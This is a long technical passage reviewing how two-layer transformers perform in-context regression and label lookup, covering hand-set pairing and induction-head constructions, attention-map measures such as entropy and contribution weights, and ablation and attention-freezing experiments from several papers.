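A model that ignores the examples and answers 0 has an error of 1. With the scale in Theorem 2, uniform averaging has a larger error than that until N reaches roughly 100,000. The theorem is correct about the limit, but it is of little use for prompts of realistic length. A better scale brings the error below 1, but adding hundreds of examples then hardly reduces it further.

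Theorem 2 can't fully explain the trained model's performance. Without positional encoding, the trained model had an error of about 0.48 at N = 30, clearly lower than 0.7, so it must use something more effective than these hand-set weights.

### Linear attention in the second layer

All of these error calculations use softmax attention in the first layer and linear attention in the second. Xing and colleagues chose linear attention for the second layer because the leftover positional codes add terms that mostly cancel there, whereas a softmax would exponentiate those terms and bias the prediction. With two softmax layers, they expect the best positional code to be a compromise, strong enough for pairing in the first layer but weak enough not to disturb the second.

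Apart from the residue, the simplification is reasonable for long prompts of paired Gaussian data. Suppose a softmax head averages the labels with weights proportional to exp(ω x_i·x_q). Applying these weights to a standard Gaussian distribution moves its mean from 0 to ωx_q and changes nothing else. The average label therefore approaches θ·(ωx_q), which is ω times the correct answer. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves a more general form of this equivalence between softmax and linear heads in the limit of infinitely many examples. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinitely long ones.

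The required prompt length depends on ω. For a query with |x_q|² = 5, the exponential weights reduce the effective sample size by a factor of about exp(−5ω²). With a thousand examples, the effective sample size is about seven at ω = 1 and more than nine hundred at ω = 0.13, the value He and colleagues found in trained one-layer models. The equivalence does not directly cover uniform averaging, where later columns average over more inputs and so have a smaller spread than earlier ones.

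### Copying from the neighbouring column

The copying step that von Oswald and colleagues proposed earlier pairs the columns differently. In their Proposition 3, every column has its own code, a unit vector attached below its contents. The query weights shift this code by one place to match the code of the next column. The value weights then copy the next column's contents and subtract the current column's code. The copied contents replace the code, so the column of x_i then holds both x_i and y_i.

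Here each input's position attends to the label after it, which a causal mask forbids. With a mask, the label's position must instead attend back to the input and copy it into the label's column, as a previous-token head does.

The proposition covers linear and softmax attention, but the softmax version requires larger scores than the printed weights produce. A matching unit code scores 1 and every other code scores 0, so in a prompt with 61 columns the softmax would give the correct column a weight of only 0.04. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 0.997.

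Copying from a neighbour also creates wrong pairs. In the original construction, the column of y_i receives the next input, x_{i+1}. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a second head that erases these columns. In the masked version, each input receives the previous example's label. For the three-example prompt, this adds the pairs (−1, 2), (2, −2) and (1, 4), whose products of −2, −4 and 4 lower the sum from 12 to 10. In long prompts the wrong pairs cancel on average, but they nearly double the squared error. The shared code avoids them because an input shares its code only with its own label.

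Some tasks have no wrong pairs to remove. In the 2023 follow-up, models learn to predict the next observation in a sequence under a causal mask. Every observation is both the label of the one before it and the input for the one after, so each pair of neighbours is a valid example. The follow-up's hand-set rule requires each column to hold the current and previous observations, and the early layers of the trained models did produce such columns.

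## Hand-set weights for looking up a label

Copying from the neighbouring column is also the first step in the standard solution to label lookup, which consists of a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. Elhage and colleagues worked out this solution in 2021 from the weights of a small language model with two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in 34 models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still describes the circuit as this pair of heads.

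### Four operations

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) breaks the circuit into four operations, which work as follows in the prompt "A 0 B 1 A".

1. Each label's column attends to the column just before it, which contains the label's item. This step uses only position.
2. The first layer copies the item into the label's column. It writes to entries that were empty until then, which Reddy calls a buffer, so the label itself stays intact.
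3. In the second layer, the query's content (A) is compared with the buffer of every column. The match is in the column of the label 0.
4. The second layer copies the content of that column, the label 0, into the query's column, and the readout turns it into a prediction.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives weights that do this with one head per layer. Each column has three blocks of entries, for content, buffer and output. Each token's content is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the dot product of two contents is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

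```
position           1    2    3    4    5
content            A    0    B    1    A
buffer             -    A    0    B    1
match with A       0    1    0    0    0

                   score                            copies
first layer        a for the previous position,     content to buffer
                   0 for all others
second layer       b × (query's content · buffer)   content to output
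```

The first column has no predecessor, and the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its buffer would also hold A and match the query. The table leaves this buffer empty to prevent the match. A construction can get the same effect by blocking attention to the first position in the second layer.

The items' columns also receive the label of the previous pair in their buffers. In regression, wrong pairs like these nearly double the squared error. Here they do no harm, because the query is an item and doesn't match a label.

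### Where a head reads and what it copies

In the second layer, the buffer part of the label's column determines how much attention the column gets, and the content part determines what the head copies from it. Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token has almost no effect on where an induction head attends, but is essential to what the head outputs.

If we change the prompt to "A 3 B 1 A", the second-layer attention map stays the same and the output changes from 0 to 3. No weight links A to 0 or 3, so the circuit works for pairs that never appeared in training.

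The layers can also divide the same computation differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. The earlier head attends from the final A to the earlier A and copies that token's positional encoding, "position 1", into the final column. The later head shifts this by one and attends to position 2. The earlier head therefore does the matching, and no label's column has to store its item. This works only if the residual stream contains positional information, which it doesn't in some models.

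### How pairing limits matching

With finite a and b, both layers spread some attention over the wrong columns. Reddy reduces the circuit to a formula that shows how the two errors combine.

The label of pair i can attend to 2i columns. Its item has score a, so its softmax weight is proportional to e^a, and each of the other 2i − 1 columns has score 0 and weight 1. Reddy replaces 2i − 1 with N, which is also its exact average over the N pairs. The fraction of the buffer that comes from the right item is then e^a/(e^a + N). The second layer multiplies this fraction by b to get the match score s, and the right label competes with 2N other columns, which all have score 0:

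```
match score                    s  =  b · e^a / (e^a + N)

attention on the right label      =  e^s / (e^s + 2N)
```

For N = 8 and b = 5, this gives:

| First layer | Right item's share of the buffer | Match score s | Attention on the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect pairing | 1 | 5.00 | 0.90 |
| a = 3 | 0.72 | 3.58 | 0.69 |
| a = 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

If the second layer attended uniformly, the right label would get 1/17, or about 0.06. With a = 0, then, matching that would be 90% accurate after perfect pairing is barely better than no matching at all. First-layer pairing caps what the second layer can achieve. (The loss that Reddy builds on this formula helps to explain the order in which the layers learn, which a later section covers.)

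Stronger matching can't make up for weak pairing when the first layer averages uniformly, although the formula implies that it can. With a = 0 and b = 45, the formula again gives s = 5, but it assumes that every column except the right label's has a score of 0. The item's own column, one place earlier, actually contains a slightly larger share of the item than the label's column does, so it always has the higher score. If the query matches the fourth of eight items and all contents are perpendicular, b = 45 puts about 40% of the attention on the item and only 18% on its label.

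The readout can ignore items, and the right label still scores higher than the others because earlier labels cannot attend to the matching item and later labels contain a smaller share of it. The lead can be very small, though. If the query matches the seventh item, the seventh label gets only one and a half times as much attention as the eighth, even with b = 45. Uniform averaging therefore preserves some of the information needed for lookup, as it does for regression, but in a form that is hard to use.

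The formula also leaves out chance similarities between items. Reddy's items are random vectors with 63 entries, and the dot product of two unrelated ones is typically about 0.13 in size. With b = 5, that moves a score up or down by about 0.6. The queries are noisy versions of items, but this is less of a problem because a query and its item still have a dot product of about 0.99 at the standard noise level.

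### Longer prompts

As in regression, a has to grow with log N to keep the pairing sharp. So does b, because s has to be about log(18N) to put 90% of the attention on the right label. That is about 5 for 8 pairs and 9.8 for 1,000.

*How Transformers Implement Induction Heads* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem from the first layer by using a penalty that increases with distance. The previous position has score 0, the one before it −p, the next −2p, and so on. The weights then form a geometric series, and the previous position gets a share of at least 1 − e^(−p) in a prompt of any length. For p = 3 that is 0.95, compared with 0.72 for a = 3 and N = 8 in Reddy's formula.

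Wang and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with one head per layer can approximate soft lookup with an error of at most a constant times e^(−p), whatever the prompt's length. Its columns need to be only twice as long as a token's vector, to hold the token and its predecessor. In soft lookup, the function being approximated spreads its own attention according to a softmax, so the bound does not determine how much attention the right label gets, which still depends on b and N. Distance cannot help the second layer in the same way, since the matching item may be anywhere in the prompt.

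### Many matches

In text, the current token has often occurred several times before, with different tokens after it. Sanford and colleagues' version of the task requires finding the most recent occurrence. A second layer that ignores position cannot distinguish that occurrence from the others, so it averages over all of them.

Edelman and colleagues study this case with Markov chains, sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. Every prompt has its own table of probabilities, which the model must estimate from the prompt. For example:

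```
position    1    2    3    4    5    6    7
content     A    B    A    C    A    B    A
buffer      -    A    B    A    C    A    B
```

The last token is A, and the buffers at positions 2, 4 and 6 match it. With large a and b, the second layer gives each of these columns a third of its attention. Their contents are B, C and B, so the output is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, which are the observed frequencies of the tokens that followed A. Edelman and colleagues call a head that computes these frequencies a statistical induction head.

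*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces this circuit to the same two numbers, one for first-layer attention to the previous token and one for second-layer matching. It also describes a circuit in which the first layer does the same pairing but the second layer averages over the whole sequence instead of matching. The model uses this average to identify which of the chains stored in its weights produced the prompt. First-layer pairing alone therefore doesn't show that a model does lookup.

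### Contexts of several tokens

One token of context is often too little. If the next token depends on the last k tokens, the circuit has to find earlier places where all k tokens match.

The most direct solution uses k heads in the first layer. One head copies the token one place back, another the token two places back, and so on, each into its own buffer. Wang and colleagues use several first-layer heads this way. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives a more general construction for sequences where each token depends on a fixed set of earlier positions, which the model distributes across its heads.

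*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that one head per layer is enough for any k. The head in the first layer packs the last k tokens into a single vector, with weights proportional to powers of 3. For k = 2, the buffer at each position contains

```
1/4 × (token one place back)  +  3/4 × (token two places back)
```

Because the weights are unequal, the buffer depends on the order of the tokens. After "A B" it is ¾A + ¼B, and after "B A" it is ¼A + ¾B. If the prompt ends in "A B", the second layer must compare each buffer with ¾A + ¼B, which describes the last two tokens, including the current one. The final column doesn't contain this vector yet, because its buffer covers the two tokens before B.

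An earlier construction used an extra layer to compute the missing vector, and a second first-layer head would also work. The proof instead uses an MLP, a small network that processes each column separately between the attention layers. For k = 2 it computes

```
new vector  =  1/4 × (current token)  +  3 × buffer  −  9/4 × (oldest token)
```

To subtract the oldest token, which is the one two places back, the MLP first has to identify it from the buffer. It can do this with a threshold because, for any k, the oldest token has more than two thirds of the total weight and the remaining tokens together have less than one third. The MLP applies the threshold with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

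Layer normalisation then scales both vectors to length one, so their dot product is 1 for an exact match and smaller otherwise. The construction also needs relative positional encodings, which depend on the distance between two columns. Each column has 6V + 3 entries for a vocabulary of V symbols, whatever the value of k.

The hand-set weights need high precision. For a prompt that ends in "A B", a context "A A" has a similarity of 0.95, so b must be large to separate it from an exact match. Each additional token of context makes the gap between the nearest miss and an exact match about nine times smaller. The theorem therefore requires a number of bits per weight that grows with k and with the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only a simplified model with k = 1.

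### Soft matching

All of these constructions approach exact counting as b grows, but exact counting is a poor estimator when matches are rare. In a sequence of 64 tokens over five symbols, each of the 25 two-token contexts occurs only two or three times on average. Any token that has not yet followed the current context gets a probability of zero.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the same circuit does something more useful when b is finite. Their construction has k copying heads in the first layer and one matching head in the second. Each position gets a score of b for every context token that agrees with the current context, so its weight is e^b raised to the number of agreements. Suppose that k = 2 and the prompt contains one exact match, ten positions where one of the two tokens matches, and fourteen where neither does:

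| | Exact match | Ten half matches | Fourteen non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| b = 2 | 38% | 52% | 10% |

With b = 2, the partial matches have more influence than the single exact match. If there is no exact match, the head uses the partial matches without needing a separate rule. Language models based on word counts have long used similar methods, falling back on shorter contexts when the full one is rare. Those methods drop the oldest words first, whereas the attention head also counts positions where only the older token matches.

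Another remedy is a token at the start of the sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues give it a fixed score and content spread equally over all symbols, so attention to it adds the same amount to every symbol's count. For the sequence "A B A C A B A", a start token with three times the weight of a match adds one to each count. This changes the prediction from 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C to 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A. If all probability tables are equally likely in advance, this is the best possible estimate, except that it leaves out the information in the first token.

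They tested these predictions with k = 2 and five symbols. Without a start token, hard matching with b = 100 did as badly as raw counting on short sequences, while a version that adjusted b to the sequence length came close to the best possible estimator. Fully trained models did as well as this adjusted version. In another task, contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. On this task, a hand-set model with two trainable numbers performed as well as fully trained transformers and beat every method that added a fixed amount to the counts. The two numbers set the matching strength for each of the two context tokens.

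In that task, the learned matching strength was greater for the more recent token. The best b therefore depends on how many exact matches the prompt contains and how informative the partial matches are, so the largest b is not always best. By contrast, the first layer of this construction, which does the pairing, copies as sharply as possible in every case.

### Lookup and regression compared

After pairing, both tasks use the same kind of second layer, but its attention is sharper in lookup. There, a large b concentrates the weight on one example, or on a few if several match. Regression has to use all the examples, because each one gives information about θ in only one direction.

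A single softmax head can only output a weighted average of the labels. That suits lookup, where the answer is one of the labels or a mixture of them. In the regression prompt from the first section, the labels are 2 and −1 but the correct answer is 5, which no weighted average can reach. To produce 5, either the readout has to rescale the average or a second head has to contribute with the opposite sign, as in He and colleagues' two-head model.

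The linear rule from the regression sections can also retrieve a label if the items are nearly perpendicular. It gives the right label a weight of about 1 and every other label a small random weight. With eight pairs and vectors of 63 entries, the small weights are typically 0.13 in size and together amount to about a third of the right label's weight. This interference grows with the square root of the number of pairs. A softmax with large b suppresses most of it, so sharp attention matters more for lookup than for regression.

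## What attention maps of trained two-layer models show

The attention maps of trained models show the same two kinds of first layer as the hand-set weights, uniform averaging and pairing. In regression, which kind appears depends on whether the model has a positional encoding. In label lookup, a single model switches from one to the other during training.

### Regression maps

Xing and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on separate regression prompts with d = 5 and N = 30. They plot the attention maps for a single prompt, with a close-up of its first five pairs (ten columns).

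Without positional encoding, the weights along each row of the first-layer map are almost equal. The map looks like the uniform-averaging example in the first section, a triangle whose rows get paler from top to bottom. The second-layer map has vertical stripes because the high weights often fall on the label columns, which are every other column.

Only half of the rows in the second-layer map, those for the input positions, affect the model's predictions. The model predicts labels at these positions, and there is no later attention layer to move information to them from the label positions.

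With a fully learned positional encoding, the first layer gives almost no weight to labels and a high weight to inputs. Xing and colleagues interpret this as each label reading its own input, which is pairing. It differs slightly from the pairing in their Theorem 3, where a label's column divides its attention equally between its input and itself. Idealised rows for the third label look like this:

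```
                           x_1   y_1   x_2   y_2   x_3   y_3
no encoding               0.17  0.17  0.17  0.17  0.17  0.17
encoding, as in the map    0     0     0     0     1     0
encoding, Theorem 3        0     0     0     0    0.5   0.5
```

A likely reason is that the theorem gives an input and its label the same code, so the label matches itself and its input equally well. Learned codes can differ within a pair, which lets the head attend more to the input. This difference in attention hardly affects the second layer, because the residual stream keeps the label in its column either way and only the scale of the product of input and label changes.

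The model's error is evidence that each label attends to its own input rather than to all the inputs so far. High weights on inputs are consistent with either. If every label spread its attention evenly over the inputs up to its own, a linear second layer would have an error of about 0.57 at N = 30, even with the best scale. Perfect pairing would give 0.17. The trained model's error was 0.188, or 0.199 with the hand-designed shared code.

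### Lookup maps before and after the jump

Reddy's lookup prompts have eight pairs and a query, which makes 17 columns. During training, accuracy on new items rises slowly for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100%. Reddy plots the attention maps for one randomly chosen prompt before and after the jump. For the second layer, the plot shows only the query's row, because the classifier that produces the answer receives only the final column.

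Before the jump, the first-layer map is uniform and the query's row has no clear pattern. Afterwards, the first-layer map has a bright stripe just below the diagonal because each token attends to the one before it, and the query's row has one bright cell, at the correct label. The hand-set lookup circuit requires these same two attention patterns.

The head that produces the stripe attends by relative position. Reddy places each prompt at a random point within a window of 65 positions, so a head that attended to fixed positions would usually miss the items.

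### Measuring the patterns

A map of one prompt might be unusual, so Reddy also defines three attention measures and averages them over 1,000 test prompts. The first is the weight from a token to the one before it in the first layer. The other two are the query's weight on the correct label and its total weight on all labels, both in the second layer. Suppose the query's row for "A 0 B 1 A" is:

```
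position     1     2     3     4     5
token        A     0     B     1     A
weight     0.05  0.60  0.05  0.20  0.10
```

The weight on the correct label is 0.60 and the total weight on labels is 0.80. (The measure that Singh and colleagues use, correct label minus wrong label, is 0.40.)

These numbers need a baseline, because uniform attention does not score zero. For prompts with eight pairs:

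| Measure | Uniform attention | Even attention to all labels | Ideal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token to previous token, layer 1 | 0.15 | – | 1 |
| Query to correct label, layer 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Query to all labels, layer 2 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows distinguish a head that has learned to find labels from one that has learned to find the correct label. Before the jump in Reddy's model, the query's row in the plotted map looks patternless, but the query's average attention to labels was already increasing. The probability that the model predicts one of the labels in the prompt, Reddy's fourth measure, also rose. This measure is based on the model's output, not its attention. The model was choosing among the eight labels in the prompt instead of all 32, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

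Researchers use a similar measure to find induction heads in language models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) feeds each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself, such as "K F Q K F Q". At the second K, it measures the head's attention weight on the first F, the token that followed K earlier. The head's score is the average of these weights over positions and 1,000 random sequences. Since the tokens are random, a high score can't come from word pairs the model has memorised.

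### Counting the positions a head reads

These measures require knowing in advance which cells to look at. Entropy is a more general measure, and it shows how widely a head spreads its attention:

```
entropy of row j            H    =  − Σ_i A_ji log A_ji
effective number of positions    =  exp(H)
```

If a head splits its attention equally between two positions, H is log 2 and the effective number is 2. For the example row above, H is 1.16 and the effective number is 3.2. The effective sample size formula from the regression section gives a lower count, 2.4, because the largest weights affect it more.

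With a causal mask, uniform attention over a 17-token prompt has an effective number of 1 in the first row and 17 in the last, so the average over all rows is 9. Li, Wu and colleagues correct for this in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) by dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. Uniform attention then always scores 1, and the example row scores 0.72.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had already used entropy to separate focused from broad heads in BERT, an early language model. The broad heads, many of them in the lower layers, typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word, which implies an effective number of at least 10. Their output was roughly an average over the whole sentence.

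Entropy does not show which positions a head reads. A previous-token head has an effective number of 1, but so does a head in which every token reads only itself, even though that head pairs no token with another. Any even split between two columns has an effective number of 2, including the one in Theorem 3. The effective number is therefore most useful together with a measure of how closely attention matches the expected pattern.

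### Reading the weights directly

An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, but not why. If a head attends from the label 0 to the item A just before it, the reason may be A's position, or the weights may link the tokens A and 0. Averaging over many prompts helps, but Muşat and colleagues look for the link more directly, in the key-query weights.

Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It has 32 possible tokens and 32 possible positions. Each first-layer column is the sum of a token's vector and a position's code, so the score between two columns splits into four parts:

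```
score when position j reads position i

   =  (token_i + code_i)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (token_j + code_j)

   =  token_i with token_j   +   token_i with code_j
    + code_i  with token_j   +   code_i  with code_j
```

Muşat and colleagues compute each part for every combination of tokens and positions. For the first layer, this gives a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Any score in any prompt is the sum of four entries, so the table covers all of the roughly 10²⁴ possible prompts with eight pairs.

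In the trained model, the largest entries of the first-layer table form a stripe in the part that compares position codes with each other. The stripe links each position to the one before it, so the head attends to A because of its position, and the identity of the tokens hardly matters.

The second layer's table is larger because a column now also contains whatever the first head copied into it. Its main feature is a diagonal in the part that compares the query's own token with the copied token. In "A 0 B 1 A", this diagonal matches the query's A to the copy of A in the column of the label 0. A third table, for the output weights, has a diagonal that makes the model predict the token the second head retrieved. The three diagonals together form the lookup circuit.

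Muşat and colleagues summarise all the weights in 19 numbers for their simplified version of the task, which uses random vectors as items and labels. With vectors of length 16, the model has 7,168 weights, but each block of the weight matrices is close to zero, a multiple of the identity, or a combination of the identity and one fixed rotation that links a label's code to its item's. After training, three of the 19 numbers are clearly larger than the rest, and these correspond to the sharpness parameters a (pairing), b (matching) and c (readout).

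The method works so well partly because the model is simple. An MLP between the layers would mix the parts of a column in ways that a table of dot products can't represent. The vectors also have 2,048 entries, so the directions for tokens, codes and copies barely overlap. With shorter vectors, the same table would be noisier.

The tables contain scores, not attention weights. Pairing needs higher scores in longer prompts, so it may not stay sharp there even when the table has a clean stripe.

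### What a uniform map can mean

An untrained layer with very small weights gives every position nearly the same score, so its attention map is nearly uniform. A uniform map in a trained model may therefore mean either that the first layer has learned nothing yet or that it has learned to average.

Both cases occur in the models described above. In Reddy's model before the jump, the first layer is uniform and the model cannot do lookup. In Xing and colleagues' model without positional encoding, the first layer is also close to uniform, but the averaging is useful, since the error is about 0.48, compared with about 1 for a one-layer model. We can tell the two cases apart only by measuring the model's performance or by changing the first layer and observing the effect, as the next section describes.

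Even an untrained first layer leaves a weak trace of each item in its label's column, as uniform averaging did in the hand-set lookup circuit. Muşat and colleagues point out that training can build on this trace.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes two further cases, in models that predict the next token of a Markov chain. In both, the first layer averages almost uniformly over the prompt, which gives the overall frequency of each token. For the sequence "A B A C A B A", these are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. One model outputs these frequencies as its prediction. The other uses them to identify which of the chains stored in its weights produced the prompt, and predicts the next token from that chain.

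The first version learns from the prompt alone and works on new chains, while the second relies on chains it has memorised. Their first-layer attention maps are similar, with a large effective number of positions and little preference for the previous token. The versions differ in how their MLPs use the average that this attention produces, which the maps don't show.

### What a head carries

An attention weight tells us how much a head reads from a column, but the effect on the output also depends on the value vector. Suppose the value vectors have just one entry, as when a head carries only a label:

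```
weight                       0.5      0.3      0.2
value                        0.1      2.0     -1.0
weight × value               0.05     0.60    -0.20     sum  0.45
share of the output          11%      133%    -44%
```

The first column gets half of the attention but contributes only 11% of the output. The third column moves the output in the opposite direction. Such differences between attention and contribution are normal in regression, where labels vary in sign and size.

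Cunningham and Muça Cirone extend this calculation to longer vectors in *Contribution Weights* (2026). A column's share of the output is its attention weight, times the length of its value vector relative to the output, times the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. They tested the measure on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters by setting the value vectors of tokens ranked as important to zero and checking how much worse the models predicted text. Rankings by raw attention weight were the least reliable, rankings by attention weight times value vector length were better, and rankings by share of the output, which also accounts for direction, were the most reliable.

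In a two-layer model, the columns that the second layer reads are also no longer the original tokens. With the hand-set averaging weights for regression, for example, the column of y_2 also contains y_1 at a fifth of the strength. The stripes in Xing and colleagues' second-layer map therefore don't mean that the head receives each label separately.

When the first layer pairs each label sharply with its input, the label's column contains little besides the label and that input. The second-layer map is then much easier to interpret, but only because we already know what the first layer did.

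### Maps that mislead

Wen, Liu and colleagues make a more general case against relying on attention maps in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They study sequences of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The natural method is to keep a list of the unclosed brackets and look at the last entry. If a transformer did this, we would expect the second-layer map to show each position attending to the last unclosed bracket.

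But other maps work just as well. Suppose the first layer works out the type and depth of every bracket, and the second layer gives an opening bracket some value vector and its closing bracket the opposite vector:

```
bracket      (      [      ]
value       +u     +w     -w        sum  +u
```

The matched pair cancels, and the remainder shows that the round bracket is still open. The second layer can compute this with uniform attention, followed by a network that decodes the result. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate valid sequences of any length. The model needs a causal mask and a start token, since otherwise a sequence would produce the same averages as that sequence written twice. In their experiments, models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

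The main theorem characterizes the possible attention maps. It assumes that the first layer's output depends only on a bracket's type and depth, and that every bracket contributes something to the second layer. Under these assumptions, a model that predicts perfectly at every length must make the contributions of matched brackets cancel. If each matched pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up as more pairs were inserted and eventually drown out the information about which bracket is still open. This condition fixes only the ratio between the attention weights on the two brackets of a pair, so many different maps satisfy it.

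Trained models did differ in their attention maps. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All had at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training, but most of their maps did not show the expected pattern. For one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' maps, summed over all cells, was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. Wen and colleagues add that even a map that looks structured may not reflect the structure of the task.

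The models were less accurate on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training. Models in which matched brackets cancelled more completely tended to be more accurate on these longer sequences, and adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. The important property was thus cancellation, which depends on keys, queries and values together and is hard to see in an attention map.

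### How far the bracket result applies

In regression, the second layer can learn from the examples with either uniform averaging or pairing in the first layer, so we can't tell from a model's success which map it has. But the two don't work equally well, and the much lower error with positional encoding suggests that the difference between the maps reflects a real difference in the computation.

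Label lookup constrains the second layer's attention more. If that layer attended uniformly, it would collect the same average from the example columns whichever item was the query, and something after the attention layers would have to pick out the right label. Muşat and colleagues' model has only a linear layer there, which cannot do this. Reddy's model has a three-layer classifier, which might be able to do it for eight pairs, but in the trained model the query attended to the correct label instead.

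The lookup results are also much more consistent than the bracket results. The attention measures followed almost the same course in all six of Reddy's training runs, whereas the bracket models' attention maps differed from one another nearly as much as random ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that readable patterns can emerge and say that their results don't contradict detailed studies of circuits in particular models.

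They also prove that one can set some weights of a large random transformer to zero in two different ways and closely approximate two quite different smaller transformers, while keeping any one chosen weight matrix identical in both approximations. So one can't tell what a model computes by looking at a single weight matrix. Muşat and colleagues avoid this problem because their interpretation combines the weights of both attention layers with those of the output layer.

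## Experiments that remove or alter parts of the model

Researchers can test what a layer does more directly by changing it and measuring how the predictions change. They can remove or alter part of the model either before or after training. The results can differ, because a model trained without a part may learn a substitute for it, even if removing the same part after training would make the model fail.

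### Layers, mask and positional encoding

Xing and colleagues removed parts before training. They trained models with one or two attention layers, with or without the causal mask, and with or without a positional encoding, on the same separate regression prompts as before (d = 5, N = 30). Only two of the eight combinations learned the task:

| Layers | Mask | No positional encoding | Trained positional encoding |
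|---|---|---|---|
| One | yes | fails | fails |
| One | no | fails | fails |
| Two | yes | error 0.485 | error 0.188 |
| Two | no | fails | fails |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. When the hand-designed shared code replaced the trained encoding, the error was 0.199. That code indicates only which input and label belong together, so this information accounts for almost all of the improvement.

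A failed run might have been too short, since these models often improve suddenly after a long plateau. Xing and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps in most experiments and 500,000 in the comparison of encodings. But all six failures have explanations other than short training. The impossibility proofs cover the one-layer models. Adding a second layer doesn't help without a mask or an encoding, because nothing in the model depends on the order of the columns. The two prompts with swapped labels from the start of the section on proofs would therefore get the same prediction at any depth. The remaining model, which had two layers and an encoding but no mask, failed for a different reason.

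### Reading the answer from the next column

The models with an encoding but no mask copied the answers during training, so their training loss was close to zero although they predicted badly in the test. Only the query's answer is missing from the prompt:

```
column            1      2      3      4      5
contents         x_1    y_1    x_2    y_2    x_q
must predict     y_1           y_2           y_q
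answer is in     col 2         col 4         nowhere
```

Therefore, only the prediction for the query requires regression, and it is one of 31 predictions in a prompt with 30 examples. A model that copied the other 30 answers and always predicted 0 for the query would have an average error of about 0.03.

Xing and colleagues test the model on a prompt that ends at the input whose output it must predict, so there is no next column to read. A masked model makes the same prediction whether or not later columns exist, so its training and test errors measure the same thing.

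Whether a model needs a mask depends partly on the training loss. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models with positional encodings and no mask on separate regression prompts, and the models still learned. The loss counted only the prediction for the query, whose label is not in the prompt, so the models had no answer to copy.

### What the reported errors average over

The errors 0.485, 0.199 and 0.188 are probably averages over all 31 predictions in a prompt, not errors after 30 examples. Xing and colleagues call them overall errors. Their training loss covers every prediction from the first input, which has no examples before it, to the query, which has 30. They say that testing follows the same formula as training when there is a mask.

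This matters for the comparison with hand-set weights. For d = 5, the best possible errors of two standard methods are:

| Method | After 30 examples | Average over 0 to 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pairing, then one gradient step | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0.10 |

Averaged over the prompt, an error of 0.188 is about half that of pairing and one gradient step, so the trained model must be doing something better than a single step. If 0.188 were the error after 30 examples, it would be almost what that method can achieve. The trained model can probably do better than a single step because it is a modified version of GPT-2, and the list of modifications doesn't include removing the MLPs or the softmax in the second layer, both of which the theorems leave out.

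The evidence for pairing from the previous section holds on either reading, because hand-set weights without pairing do even worse with fewer examples.

Xing and colleagues also reduced the width of the columns from 64 to 12, which leaves too few dimensions for 30 perpendicular codes. The error at N = 30 rose to 0.39, but it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.19). With 42 examples the error fell to 0.23, even though the codes were more crowded. Part of that fall is automatic, since the first few predictions count for less in a longer prompt. Crowding therefore seems to make pairing harder without preventing it, but a narrower model also has less room for everything else it computes.

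### Freezing the first layer

Without a positional encoding, the first-layer attention map is almost uniform. To test whether the small remaining differences matter, Xing and colleagues held the first layer's key-query weights at zero, which forces exactly uniform averaging, and trained the rest of the model as usual. The error curve changed only slightly.

A model without an encoding therefore gains almost nothing by learning where its first layer should attend. The test doesn't show that such a model uses the hand-set weights from Theorem 2, because training could still change all its other parameters, including the first layer's value weights.

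Xing and colleagues report no matching test with a positional encoding. With all attention scores fixed at zero, the encoding could not direct a label's attention to its own input, so the two-layer account predicts that the error would rise from 0.188 to much nearer 0.485.

The effect of freezing depends on what exactly stays fixed. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained three versions of a transformer on lookup prompts with up to 30 pairs:

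| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% |
| Key and query weights frozen at random values, all layers | 97.0% |
| Attention maps frozen at random values, all layers | 11.2% |

In the second version, the attention maps can still change because attention scores depend on the contents of the columns as well as on W_Q and W_K. Training can shape those contents through the embeddings and the value weights. Dong and colleagues found that induction heads formed even though the key and query weights stayed random.

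In the third version, every prompt gets the same attention maps, so no layer can match the query with an item. This version did no better than picking a random label from the prompt, which would be right about 13% of the time.

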